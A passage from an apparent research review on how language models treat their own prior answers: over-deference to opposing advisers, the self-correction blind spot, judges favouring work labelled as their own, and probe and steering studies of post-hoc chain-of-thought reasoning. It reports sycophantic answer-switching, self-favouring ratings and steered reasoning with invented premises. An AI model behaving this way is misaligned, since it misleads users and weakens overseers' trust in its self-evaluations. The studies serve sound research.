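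Newer evidence is mixed on whether models favor an answer because it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user, whether or not the answers were right. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced this overconfidence without retraining. The self-correction blind spot also depends on who appears to have written the text.

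Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found little sign that Qwen3.5-27B is more likely to keep an answer because it is labelled as the model's own. Ni used multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The model gave up 27.6% of its right answers after a one-sentence note naming a wrong option, but only 1.9% when its earlier reasoning and answer appeared before the note. After allowing for changes that occurred without any note, this earlier text reduced the note's effect by 22.3 percentage points when labelled as the model's own and by 22.2 when labelled as another participant's.

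These results may be compatible, because Kumaran and colleagues displayed only a letter, while Ni displayed several sentences of reasoning. The model can check that reasoning and find support for the answer in it, whoever wrote it, which isn't possible with a letter alone. Ni also tried showing another participant's answer without the reasoning, which is the closest comparison, but about a fifth of those outputs hit the length limit and the result was inconclusive. Ni's data also can't exclude an ownership effect of about five points.

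Ni's experiment also shows the downside of this protection. When the model's first answer was wrong, a note naming the right option led it to correct 80.2% of its mistakes if its earlier reasoning was absent, but only 23.3% if the reasoning was visible. Adding a true explanation to the note raised the second figure to 71.4%. So the model could still change its answer when given an argument, but seeing its earlier reasoning made it less likely to change any answer, right or wrong, when the note only asserted a different one.

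### How much an adviser's disagreement should count

Refusing to change an answer is reasonable if the adviser is unreliable. To judge whether Gemma changed too little or too much, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a model is 0.8 confident in option B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy says A. If B is right, the adviser says A by mistake 30% of the time. If A is right, the adviser says A 70% of the time. The updated probability of B is:

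P(B | adviser says A) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The model should become less confident in B but still choose it. If the adviser had said B, the same calculation would have raised the model's confidence to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90.

On a question with two options, the ideal reasoner favours the adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far more readily when its first answer was hidden:

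| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching is rational | Confidence below which Gemma switched over half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss and should not affect the answer. But Gemma usually followed such an adviser unless its own confidence was above 0.77.

Across all accuracy levels, when the model couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence in that answer by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule calls for. In the worked example, the correct drop is about 0.17. A drop 2.58 times as large would be about 0.43, leaving the model's confidence in B at 0.37, so it would switch to A. Gemma gave supporting advice close to the right weight, at 1.095 times the Bayesian update.

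The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, although according to the prompt both had trained on the same data. This assumption is unlikely to explain the overreaction. If two models tend to make the same mistakes, an adviser of a given accuracy is less likely to be right when it disagrees, so the model should give its objection less weight.

### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

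The two biases push in opposite directions. Seeing its own answer makes the model too confident, while opposing advice makes it lose too much confidence. The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was, on average, above or below the Bayesian value:

| Advice | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.210 | +0.001 |
| Agrees | +0.090 | +0.051 |
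| Disagrees | +0.086 | −0.300 |

Gemma was overconfident and never changed its answer when that answer was visible and it received no advice. It changed its answer much too readily when the answer was hidden and an adviser disagreed. When the answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, the two errors partly cancelled out.

A model can reach a sensible level of confidence through two mistakes that nearly cancel out. Kumaran and colleagues found that, once they had allowed for the boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice had twice the effect it should have. In the worked example, confidence starts at 0.80. Adding 0.21 for the visible answer and subtracting 0.34, twice the correct drop of 0.17, gives 0.67, close to the ideal 0.63. This is only a rough illustration, because it applies average effects to a single case.

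GPT-4o changed only 0.7% of the answers it could see when it received no advice, but 83.8% when an adviser disagreed. Giving way to an objection is therefore poor evidence that a model would reconsider its answer on its own. Training that only reduces stubbornness could make a model worse at resisting bad advice.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential to criticism, but they did not test this. They also note that a model that was simply deferential would give too much weight to agreement as well, but Gemma barely did this.

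### Results on other models

All four models in the table changed visible answers less often than hidden ones. The last column shows how much confidence the models lost in hidden answers after opposing advice, relative to the Bayesian update.

| Model | Visible answers changed after opposing advice | Hidden answers changed after opposing advice | Gap between hidden and visible, all advice | Overweighting of opposing advice |
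|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% | 19.4 points | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% | 16.7 points | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% | 15.3 points | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% | 24.5 points | Not measured |

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, still showed the bias, so training a model to reason at length did not by itself remove it. Kumaran and colleagues could not obtain o1-preview's answer probabilities and tested it on only 150 questions per condition. They also tested a small DeepSeek model but did not analyse it further, because it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed.

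These models are now old, and most of the tests used two options and a one-letter reply. The researchers also found the same two biases in Gemma 3 12B on four-option factual questions, and a statistical model fitted to those results predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics. But the main change rates combine right and wrong first answers. Gemma was right about three-quarters of the time, so many of the answers it kept were correct, and the rates do not show how many corrections the bias prevented.

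Kumaran and colleagues published a version of the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) tried to reduce the bias through fine-tuning. Kumaran's follow-up on newer models, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), examined what a model's stated confidence measures. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a later prompt, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

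Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This held for four models answering without extended reasoning, including Gemma 4 31B, and for four reasoning models, including Kimi K2 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. In the models without extended reasoning, the probabilities assigned to the answer options were a better guide to correctness. The experiment does not repeat the comparison between shown and hidden answers, because the answer was always visible when the models made their choice. But it does suggest that a model's stated confidence is often a guide to how firmly it will stand by an answer, and a much weaker guide to whether the answer needs revising.

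## Whether models go easier on errors in their own output

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured the self-correction blind spot by comparing how often models correct the same error in a user's message and in their own output. Across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The gap is large for errors inserted into a model's output, but there is much less evidence of it for errors that models make themselves.

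### Measuring the blind spot

In the simplest case, a user asks for 1 + 1. In one version of the test, the researcher prefills the model's output with "The answer is 3", and the model ends its reply there. In the other, the same words follow the question in the user's message, and the model replies that the answer is 2. The second reply shows that the model could have corrected the error in the first version.

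The blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right final answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (correction rate in the model's output / correction rate in the user's message)

Suppose a model corrects 28% of the errors in its own output and 80% of those in the user's message. The blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65, or 65%. A value of 0 means the model corrects both kinds of error at the same rate, and a negative value means it corrects errors in its own output at a higher rate.

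The blind spot is a ratio, so it can make a modest difference look large. On the hardest of Tsui's three question sets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected 18.1% of errors in the user's message and 2.0% of errors in its own output. This gives a blind spot of 89%, although the model failed to correct most errors in either place.

The three sets differ in difficulty and in where the errors came from:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer.
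- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each worked solution, and a second model checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with flawed solutions that a language model had really written.

The table gives the average correction rates for the 14 models. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's output.

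| Question set | Error in user's message | Error in model's output | Model's output plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Correction rates varied widely between models. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the SCLI5 errors in its own output, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%. Four of the models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic puzzles and questions about tracking shuffled objects, so the effect isn't limited to mathematics.

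Tsui also tested two closed models from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 did worst on the easiest set, where it corrected 99.7% of errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own output. Both models are now old, and the figures may not apply to their successors.

### Errors that models made themselves

Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made on mathematics and factual questions and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

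The formula doesn't work here because the correction rate in the model's own output is zero by definition. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model could have caught but didn't. The model may be unable to recognise the remaining errors wherever they appear. Even the lower bound is uncertain, since a model replying to a user can solve the problem afresh and may reach the right answer without noticing the error. The 64.5% average is therefore a poor estimate of how often the blind spot causes mistakes in ordinary use.

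*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) avoided part of this problem by studying questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Four open models attempted mathematics problems and stated their confidence after every step. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then located the first wrong step in each failed solution, which gave 2,017 errors.

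The models showed almost no sign of detecting these errors. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that the solution was still on track ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of the errors for Llama-3.1-8B and at fewer than 2% for the other three models.

A model's internal state may still contain some information about the error. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a 2026 paper, examined activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each token. Activations just after an answer were better than the model's stated confidence at predicting whether it would detect an error. They also predicted which errors it could fix.

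### Fine-tuning on corrections

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and correcting it. In five widely used collections of these examples, the median text contained none of the words and phrases that often begin a correction, such as "wait", "however" and "hold on". In two collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

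A training experiment provides stronger evidence about the cause than word counts, which can't establish it. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned something more general than how to correct particular calculations.

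| Question set | User's message, before → after | Model's output, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 83% → 9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97% → 35% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 89% → 21% |

The model became much better at correcting errors in its own output. But on two of the three sets it also became worse at correcting errors in the user's message, which lowers the measured blind spot too. If the correction rate for user messages on SCLI5 had stayed at 79.7%, the blind spot there would have fallen to 22% instead of 9%.

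Models trained on far more reasoning text show a similar pattern. Two Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning traces had blind spots that were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the models Tsui compared them with. In two of the three sets, the larger model did slightly better on errors in its own output than on errors in the user's message.

These tests all used inserted errors, so they don't show that the fine-tuned models would catch more of their own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on artificial errors did not make models catch more of their own errors, even when the artificial ones covered a wide range of plausible mistakes.

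### What adding "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With "Wait" added, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 90.2% accuracy across the three sets, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that the models already had much of the ability to correct these errors but did not use it.

Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. A model that has just written "The answer is 3" has finished its task, so it will most likely end the reply. Adding "Wait" makes it continue, which gives it a chance to find the error. In the user-message version, the model always has to write a new reply, so it gets that chance without "Wait".

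Every answer in *Self-Correction Bench* is also wrong, so the test can't show whether "Wait" makes models abandon right answers. About half of the SCLI5 questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model can get these right just by switching to the other number.

Theron ran the missing test on correct steps. After a step, Theron changed the model's stated confidence to either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. When the step was wrong, setting the confidence to 10% rather than 95% raised the share of problems the models solved by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. When the step was correct, setting it to 10% lowered that share by up to 22.8 points.

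Doubt therefore makes a model more likely to change course whether the step it doubts is right or wrong. If doubt helped on wrong steps as much as it hurt on right ones, inserting it would help overall only if more than half of the chosen steps were wrong. A model that can't tell which of its steps are wrong has no good way to choose where to insert doubt.

### The role of the speaker

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two versions inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each inserted error, Tsui recorded the activations at the error's last token, once with the error in the model's output and once with it in the user's message. Averaging the differences over N errors gives a direction in the space of activations:

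direction = (1/N) × sum of (activations in model's output − activations in user's message)

Subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model processes its own output should make the error look more like the user's. Subtracting three times the direction raised Llama's correction rate on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 1.9%. Qwen's rate rose from 19.0% to 31.4% at three times the direction and to 60.8% at five times. The direction came from GSM8K-SC but also worked on the other sets, except for Qwen on SCLI5, where its blind spot was small and left little room for improvement.

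Both models still corrected more errors when the errors were actually in the user's message, so the direction explains only part of the gap. "Wait" seems to work differently, because it hardly moved the activations along this direction.

Moving an error from the user's message to the model's output changes both who appears to have written it and whether the model is continuing a reply or starting a new one. Tsui's experiment can't separate these two changes, so it doesn't show that the models go easy on errors because they recognise them as their own. Tsui therefore describes the direction as one of conversational role, not authorship. At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes began a new assistant turn before correcting the error, which suggests that the direction carries at least some information about turns.

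Starting a new conversation doesn't necessarily help a model review its own longer work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found no significant difference between a model's reviews of its own code and documents in the same session and its reviews in a new one, though some of the records were of doubtful quality.

### Recovering from an error partway through a reply

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that models without long reasoning can sometimes recover from an inserted error without prompting. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then changed one number, operation or phrase, and the original model continued from the altered text.

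One problem gives a worker's overtime rate as 1.2 times the normal rate. The altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued by pointing out that the problem says 1.2, and recalculated. The results on GSM8K varied greatly by model:

| Model | Accuracy with no inserted error | Accuracy after an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
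| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |

Silver and colleagues conclude that models correct themselves more often than earlier work suggested. This seems to contradict the large blind spot, mainly because the papers compare fairly similar recovery rates with different baselines. On GSM8K-SC, Tsui found that Llama 3.3 70B corrected 27.5% of the errors in its own output, which is lower than in the table, and that Qwen 2.5 72B corrected 58.0%, which is higher. A recovery rate of 43% is high for a model that supposedly can't correct itself, but low for one that would correct nearly all the same errors in a user's message. Silver and colleagues didn't test errors in a user's message, so we can't tell from their results whether there was a blind spot.

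The designs also differ in how easy they make it to recover. Silver and colleagues put the error in the middle of an unfinished solution, so the model had to keep writing and might reread the problem while doing so, whereas an SCLI5 error is a finished answer. Many of the numbers Silver and colleagues altered also directly contradicted the question, which makes them easier to spot than a flaw in the logic. The researchers acknowledge that their errors may have been unusually easy to detect.

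They repeated the test with opening text written by another model. For most models this made little difference. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 46.4% when it continued the other model's text and 43.1% when it continued its own. But QwQ, an early reasoning model, fell from 66.4% with its own text to 24.0% with the other model's. QwQ's habit of checking its work seems to have depended on the preceding text being in its usual style. A test that starts from another model's writing could therefore underestimate how well a model like QwQ recovers from its own mistakes.

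Even reasoning models struggle when the misleading text is long. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on several kinds of bad reasoning. When asked directly, the larger models almost always recognised reasoning about an unrelated question as unhelpful. But when the same text appeared at the start of their own reasoning, they often continued it, and their accuracy fell sharply.

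The models were much worse at recognising reasoning that addressed the right question but contained mistakes, so lack of ability may explain many of those failures. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after such reasoning raised accuracy substantially, but to no more than about half its normal level. This reasoning was another model's complete work, and some of it ended by declaring that the wrong answer had been checked, whereas Tsui's inserted solutions were mostly short.

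The researchers also read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short passage about an unrelated question. In 29 of them, the model questioned its reasoning at least once, but it checked only details of the wrong problem and did not go back to the question it was meant to answer.

### Ratings of work labelled as the model's own

A model could also go easy on its own work when it acts as a judge. This is hard to measure, because a model that rates its own work highly may have done better work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated bias from quality by changing only the label for who did the work.

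Ten models each chose 20 story elements, such as events or characters, from a list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. Because the elements were already written, the choices did not reveal a model's writing style. The same ten models then rated the choices from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own choices higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its choices highly. Two judges gave almost everything the same scores. After excluding them and adjusting for the quality of the choices and each judge's strictness, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, effectively zero.

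They then labelled choices as either "your own selection" or from "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Choices labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than the same choices labelled as another model's. The true source of the choices had no significant effect.

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but they differed in how their scores compared with those they gave without labels:

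| Judge | Change when labelled as own | Change when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Six judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 | +0.08 to +0.30 | −0.20 to −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | No significant change |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.5 | No significant change | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

GPT-5.5 therefore marked down work attributed to others without raising scores for work attributed to itself, and Llama 4 Maverick marked down work with either label. A gap between scores under the two labels doesn't by itself show that a model overrates its own work.

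Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect with research proposals, which the models rated from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. General favouritism would not explain the lower feasibility score. Neither task had right answers, so the experiment shows that labels change ratings but not whether they make models miss errors.

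How a model learns that work is its own may also matter. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judged the same work more leniently when it appeared in their own part of the conversation, but just telling them they had written it made little difference.

### One tendency or several

Sycophancy usually means agreeing with users or flattering them too readily, but a model's leniency towards its own output could also be called sycophancy. The evidence points to at least three effects behind this leniency rather than a single cause. A model may stop without checking a finished answer, treat text differently because of its place in the conversation, or change a rating because of a label.

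These effects respond to different things. Adding "Wait" corrects many errors but barely affects the internal signal for conversational role. Labels change ratings even when the work stays in the same part of the prompt and contains no particular error. Gemma's reluctance to change a visible answer disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the answer to another model, so it resembles a label effect more than a failure to check. Any of these effects, or simply poor judgement of quality, could explain why models at Epoch AI preferred their own output to better human work.

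Sycophancy towards users also seems to be several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that repeating a user's false claim and praising the user are separate behaviours. The test can also affect whether two behaviours look connected. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had no room to finish reasoning, giving in to a user's mistaken objection and correcting a real error looked like one tendency to change answers. With longer replies, the two behaviours looked separate, and correction became the larger effect.

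The experiments overlap too little to rule out a common cause for the blind spot and the label effect. Tsui's experiments and those of Chae and colleagues share only one model, Llama 4 Maverick. A better test would measure both effects in the same models, then train those models to correct errors in their own output and see whether their ratings of work labelled as their own also changed.

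## Whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning starts

A model may favour an answer before it starts writing, and its reasoning may then only justify that answer. On simple yes/no questions, researchers can often predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before its reasoning begins. The prediction is less accurate when the model needs the reasoning to find the answer, and even an easily predicted answer can change.

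### How probes and steering work

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something about a model from its activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built one from 500 yes/no questions per task. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They then averaged these separately for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted:

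w = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations, similar to the direction for conversational role that Tsui found. A new question scores high if its activations point the same way as w. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) before "yes" and (1, 2) before "no". Then w would be the difference, (2, −1). A question with activations (2.5, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.66 with w, and one with (1, 3) has −0.14, so the model is more likely to end up answering "yes" to the first.

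Cox and colleagues measured the probe's success by its AUC, the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUC doesn't show that the model uses this information. Steering tests that by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + α × w

A positive α pushes the answer towards "yes" and a negative α pushes it towards "no". Any large disturbance might change some answers, so the researchers compared w with random vectors of the same length at right angles to it.

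### Steering a model into a wrong answer

Cox and colleagues tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of which had been trained to reason at length. They also took correct responses and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version that GPT-5 had altered to imply the opposite answer. The table shows the results averaged over the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained from reasoning | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
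|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Judging claims about sport | 0.910 | 9.4 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points | 6% | 32% |

The probe worked best on the two tasks where reasoning barely improved accuracy. But an answer the probe could predict was not necessarily fixed. On the anachronisms task, the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach the answer, yet they usually abandoned a correct answer when the reasoning supported the wrong one.

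For every model and task, steering along w changed answers more often than steering in a random direction. At high strengths, random steering changed about half of the answers, as guessing would on a yes/no question. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, whose answers changed less often under random steering.

When steering made a right answer wrong, GPT-5-mini judged whether the reasoning contained false premises and whether the conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200 such responses, it found three kinds of faulty reasoning:

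- In 47 responses (24%), the model made up a false premise that supported the new answer. One response called the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player.
- In 40 responses (20%), the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement that limes were the cheapest to be implausible.
- In 108 responses (54%), the reasoning had both faults. These became more common as steering grew stronger.

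The judge called the other five sound, probably by mistake. It gave the same label 81.5% of the time when it repeated the task.

The limes example suggests that the signal can change the answer without first changing the reasoning. However, Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token it wrote, including the answer, so they acknowledge that they may simply have pushed it towards the word "no" at the end. Their results show that w influences the answer, but not that the answer was fixed before the reasoning started.

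### Results on reasoning models

The evidence is weaker for models trained to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on gpt-oss-20b, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than steering in a random direction did.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect on a different kind of decision, whether to call a tool or reply without one. The paper tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. At the strongest settings, steering reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, while steering with a direction from an unrelated true/false task reversed none.

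The model often defended the new decision in its reasoning. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", it normally explained that it had no tool for playing music. After steering, it argued that the right response was to set the volume to 100, and did so. A model may be able to judge from the request and the list of tools whether it needs a tool, which could explain why this decision is easier to predict than the answer to a logic problem.

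### Beliefs that models already hold

Steering gives a model an artificial belief, but a model's own beliefs may bias its reasoning in a similar way. Sadhu and colleagues measured confirmation bias when models received new facts. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for it when the only new material was the model's own reasoning. They split the process into two stages:

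P(reasoning, answer | question, belief) = P(reasoning | question, belief) × P(answer | question, reasoning, belief)

The researchers estimated a model's belief from the probabilities it gave to each option when it answered directly. In their main analysis, of Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, when the model's belief was stronger, its reasoning was shorter, supported the original answer more often, and gave fewer reasons to reject the other options. When its belief was weaker, the model more often chose a different answer from the one its reasoning supported.

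Reasoning lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on these questions from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems, where prior beliefs presumably matter less. These are correlations in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Keeping a strong belief is also often sensible, because the belief may well be right. Internal belief also seems to matter for retraction, when a model must acknowledge that an answer it just gave is wrong.

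*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a question that invites a wrong answer. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo used five versions of the system prompt, with and without extended thinking. Across 210 rollouts, the model recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times, so 95% of its 204 recommendations were wrong.

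Extended thinking helped by only about five percentage points. The benefit appeared larger in an earlier run, but that run's limit of 1,024 tokens cut off many rollouts before the model answered.

The model may have made these mistakes because it overlooked the need to bring the car, so they don't show that it chose an answer before reasoning. Jo therefore used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 rollouts (68%), compared with 17% of usable readings on unrelated text. The 15 included five of the six rollouts that ended in "drive", so the model may sometimes overcome an early preference for walking. But the oracle was very sensitive to wording. When the recommendation was already in the text, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases with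 one phrasing and 2 of 16 with another. All these results come from variants of one question put to one open model.

### When an answer becomes stable

Researchers can also track a model's preferred answer by stopping its reasoning at several points. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) did this for image-based multiple-choice questions that models had answered wrongly. They scored the options after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. They defined the model's commitment as the first point where the wrong option ranked first and stayed first, and called it premature if it came by the halfway point.

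For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an average of 33.8% of errors were premature across five sets of questions. In the rest, the wrong option became stable only in the second half, so early commitment can't explain most of the mistakes. The image also still supported the right option. When Pan and colleagues replaced it with a blank, blurred or unrelated image, the right option lost more probability than the wrong one. They then shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image as it gave its answer, without changing its reasoning. This corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of wrong answers and made 1.4% to 3.4% of right answers wrong, depending on the benchmark.

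In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b sometimes favoured a different answer, to which it gave an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped it. Such changes are more likely to be real revisions than the many checks after the boundary, which rarely altered the answer.

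The text after the boundary still had some influence on the answer. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in that text, gpt-oss-20b's answer changed in 5% of runs, and when they altered half, the answer changed in 28%. They excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, so these timings don't apply to easy questions.

How early the answer is fixed depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b early in the reasoning on questions that mostly required recall. On graduate-level science questions, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. Backtracking occurred mostly in responses where the probe's prediction shifted sharply, which suggests that backtracking often reflects real uncertainty, but it was unclear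 whether the two happened at the same point. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents changed their preferred action six times on average before settling on one, typically around the middle of their reasoning.

### Readable information and a settled decision

Information about an answer may be present in a model's activations before the model settles on that answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) showed this with addition problems, using three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of training. Dalton stopped the reasoning at many points and asked for the answer. The models often answered correctly straight after reading the question, but accuracy fell sharply once the reasoning began and recovered only near the end.

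Dalton counted a model as committed from the first answer that was right and stayed right. If its answers were right, wrong, wrong, right and right, it committed at the fourth. Halfway through the reasoning, 0% to 18.8% of cases had reached a stable right answer, depending on the length of the numbers, which version wrote the reasoning and which version read it. This measure leaves out stable wrong answers, and a model interrupted in the middle of a sum may give a partial result, so the model could sometimes commit internally earlier than the measure shows.

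In a further test, seeing a wrong solution often kept the model from giving a correct answer it could reach without reasoning. Dalton found ten problems that both the first and last versions of the model solved without reasoning, then showed both versions a complete but wrong solution to each, written by the first version. The first version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the last version on seven.

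Probes could also detect some of the steps in the sum. Before the reasoning began, they predicted whether a column would receive a carried 1 with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. But steering along the probe's direction affected the answer no more than a random push did.

A probe can also pick up the next word instead of the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined logic problems in which a model mentioned a wrong candidate before giving the right answer. Just before that mention, a probe of Qwen3.5-4B identified the wrong candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained on the same activations to find the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

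Han and colleagues found the reverse pattern when they tested Qwen3-8B on general knowledge questions. Probes could read the model's final answer more easily than the next option it would mention, even before any option had appeared in the reasoning. The two tests used different models, tasks and probes, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Even the Qwen3-8B result doesn't show when the model decided, because a preference that probes can read may still change.

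### What a probe would have to show after training

None of these experiments compared a model before and after training it to recover from wrong starts. Suppose researchers did this training, then inserted "17 × 24 = 398" at the start of the model's output. To be evidence of revision, a probe's prediction should change from 398 to 408 before the model writes 408, and stay there. A second probe should predict the next number the model will write, to rule out the effect that Han and colleagues found.

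The researchers would also need to insert a correct start, such as "2 × 199 = 398", and check that the prediction stays at 398. If it moves away from 398, the model has probably just learned to doubt whatever answer it starts with. This check matters because steering a model's internal confidence can change how readily it backtracks or finishes reasoning, even at settings chosen to keep accuracy nearly constant (*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, 2026).

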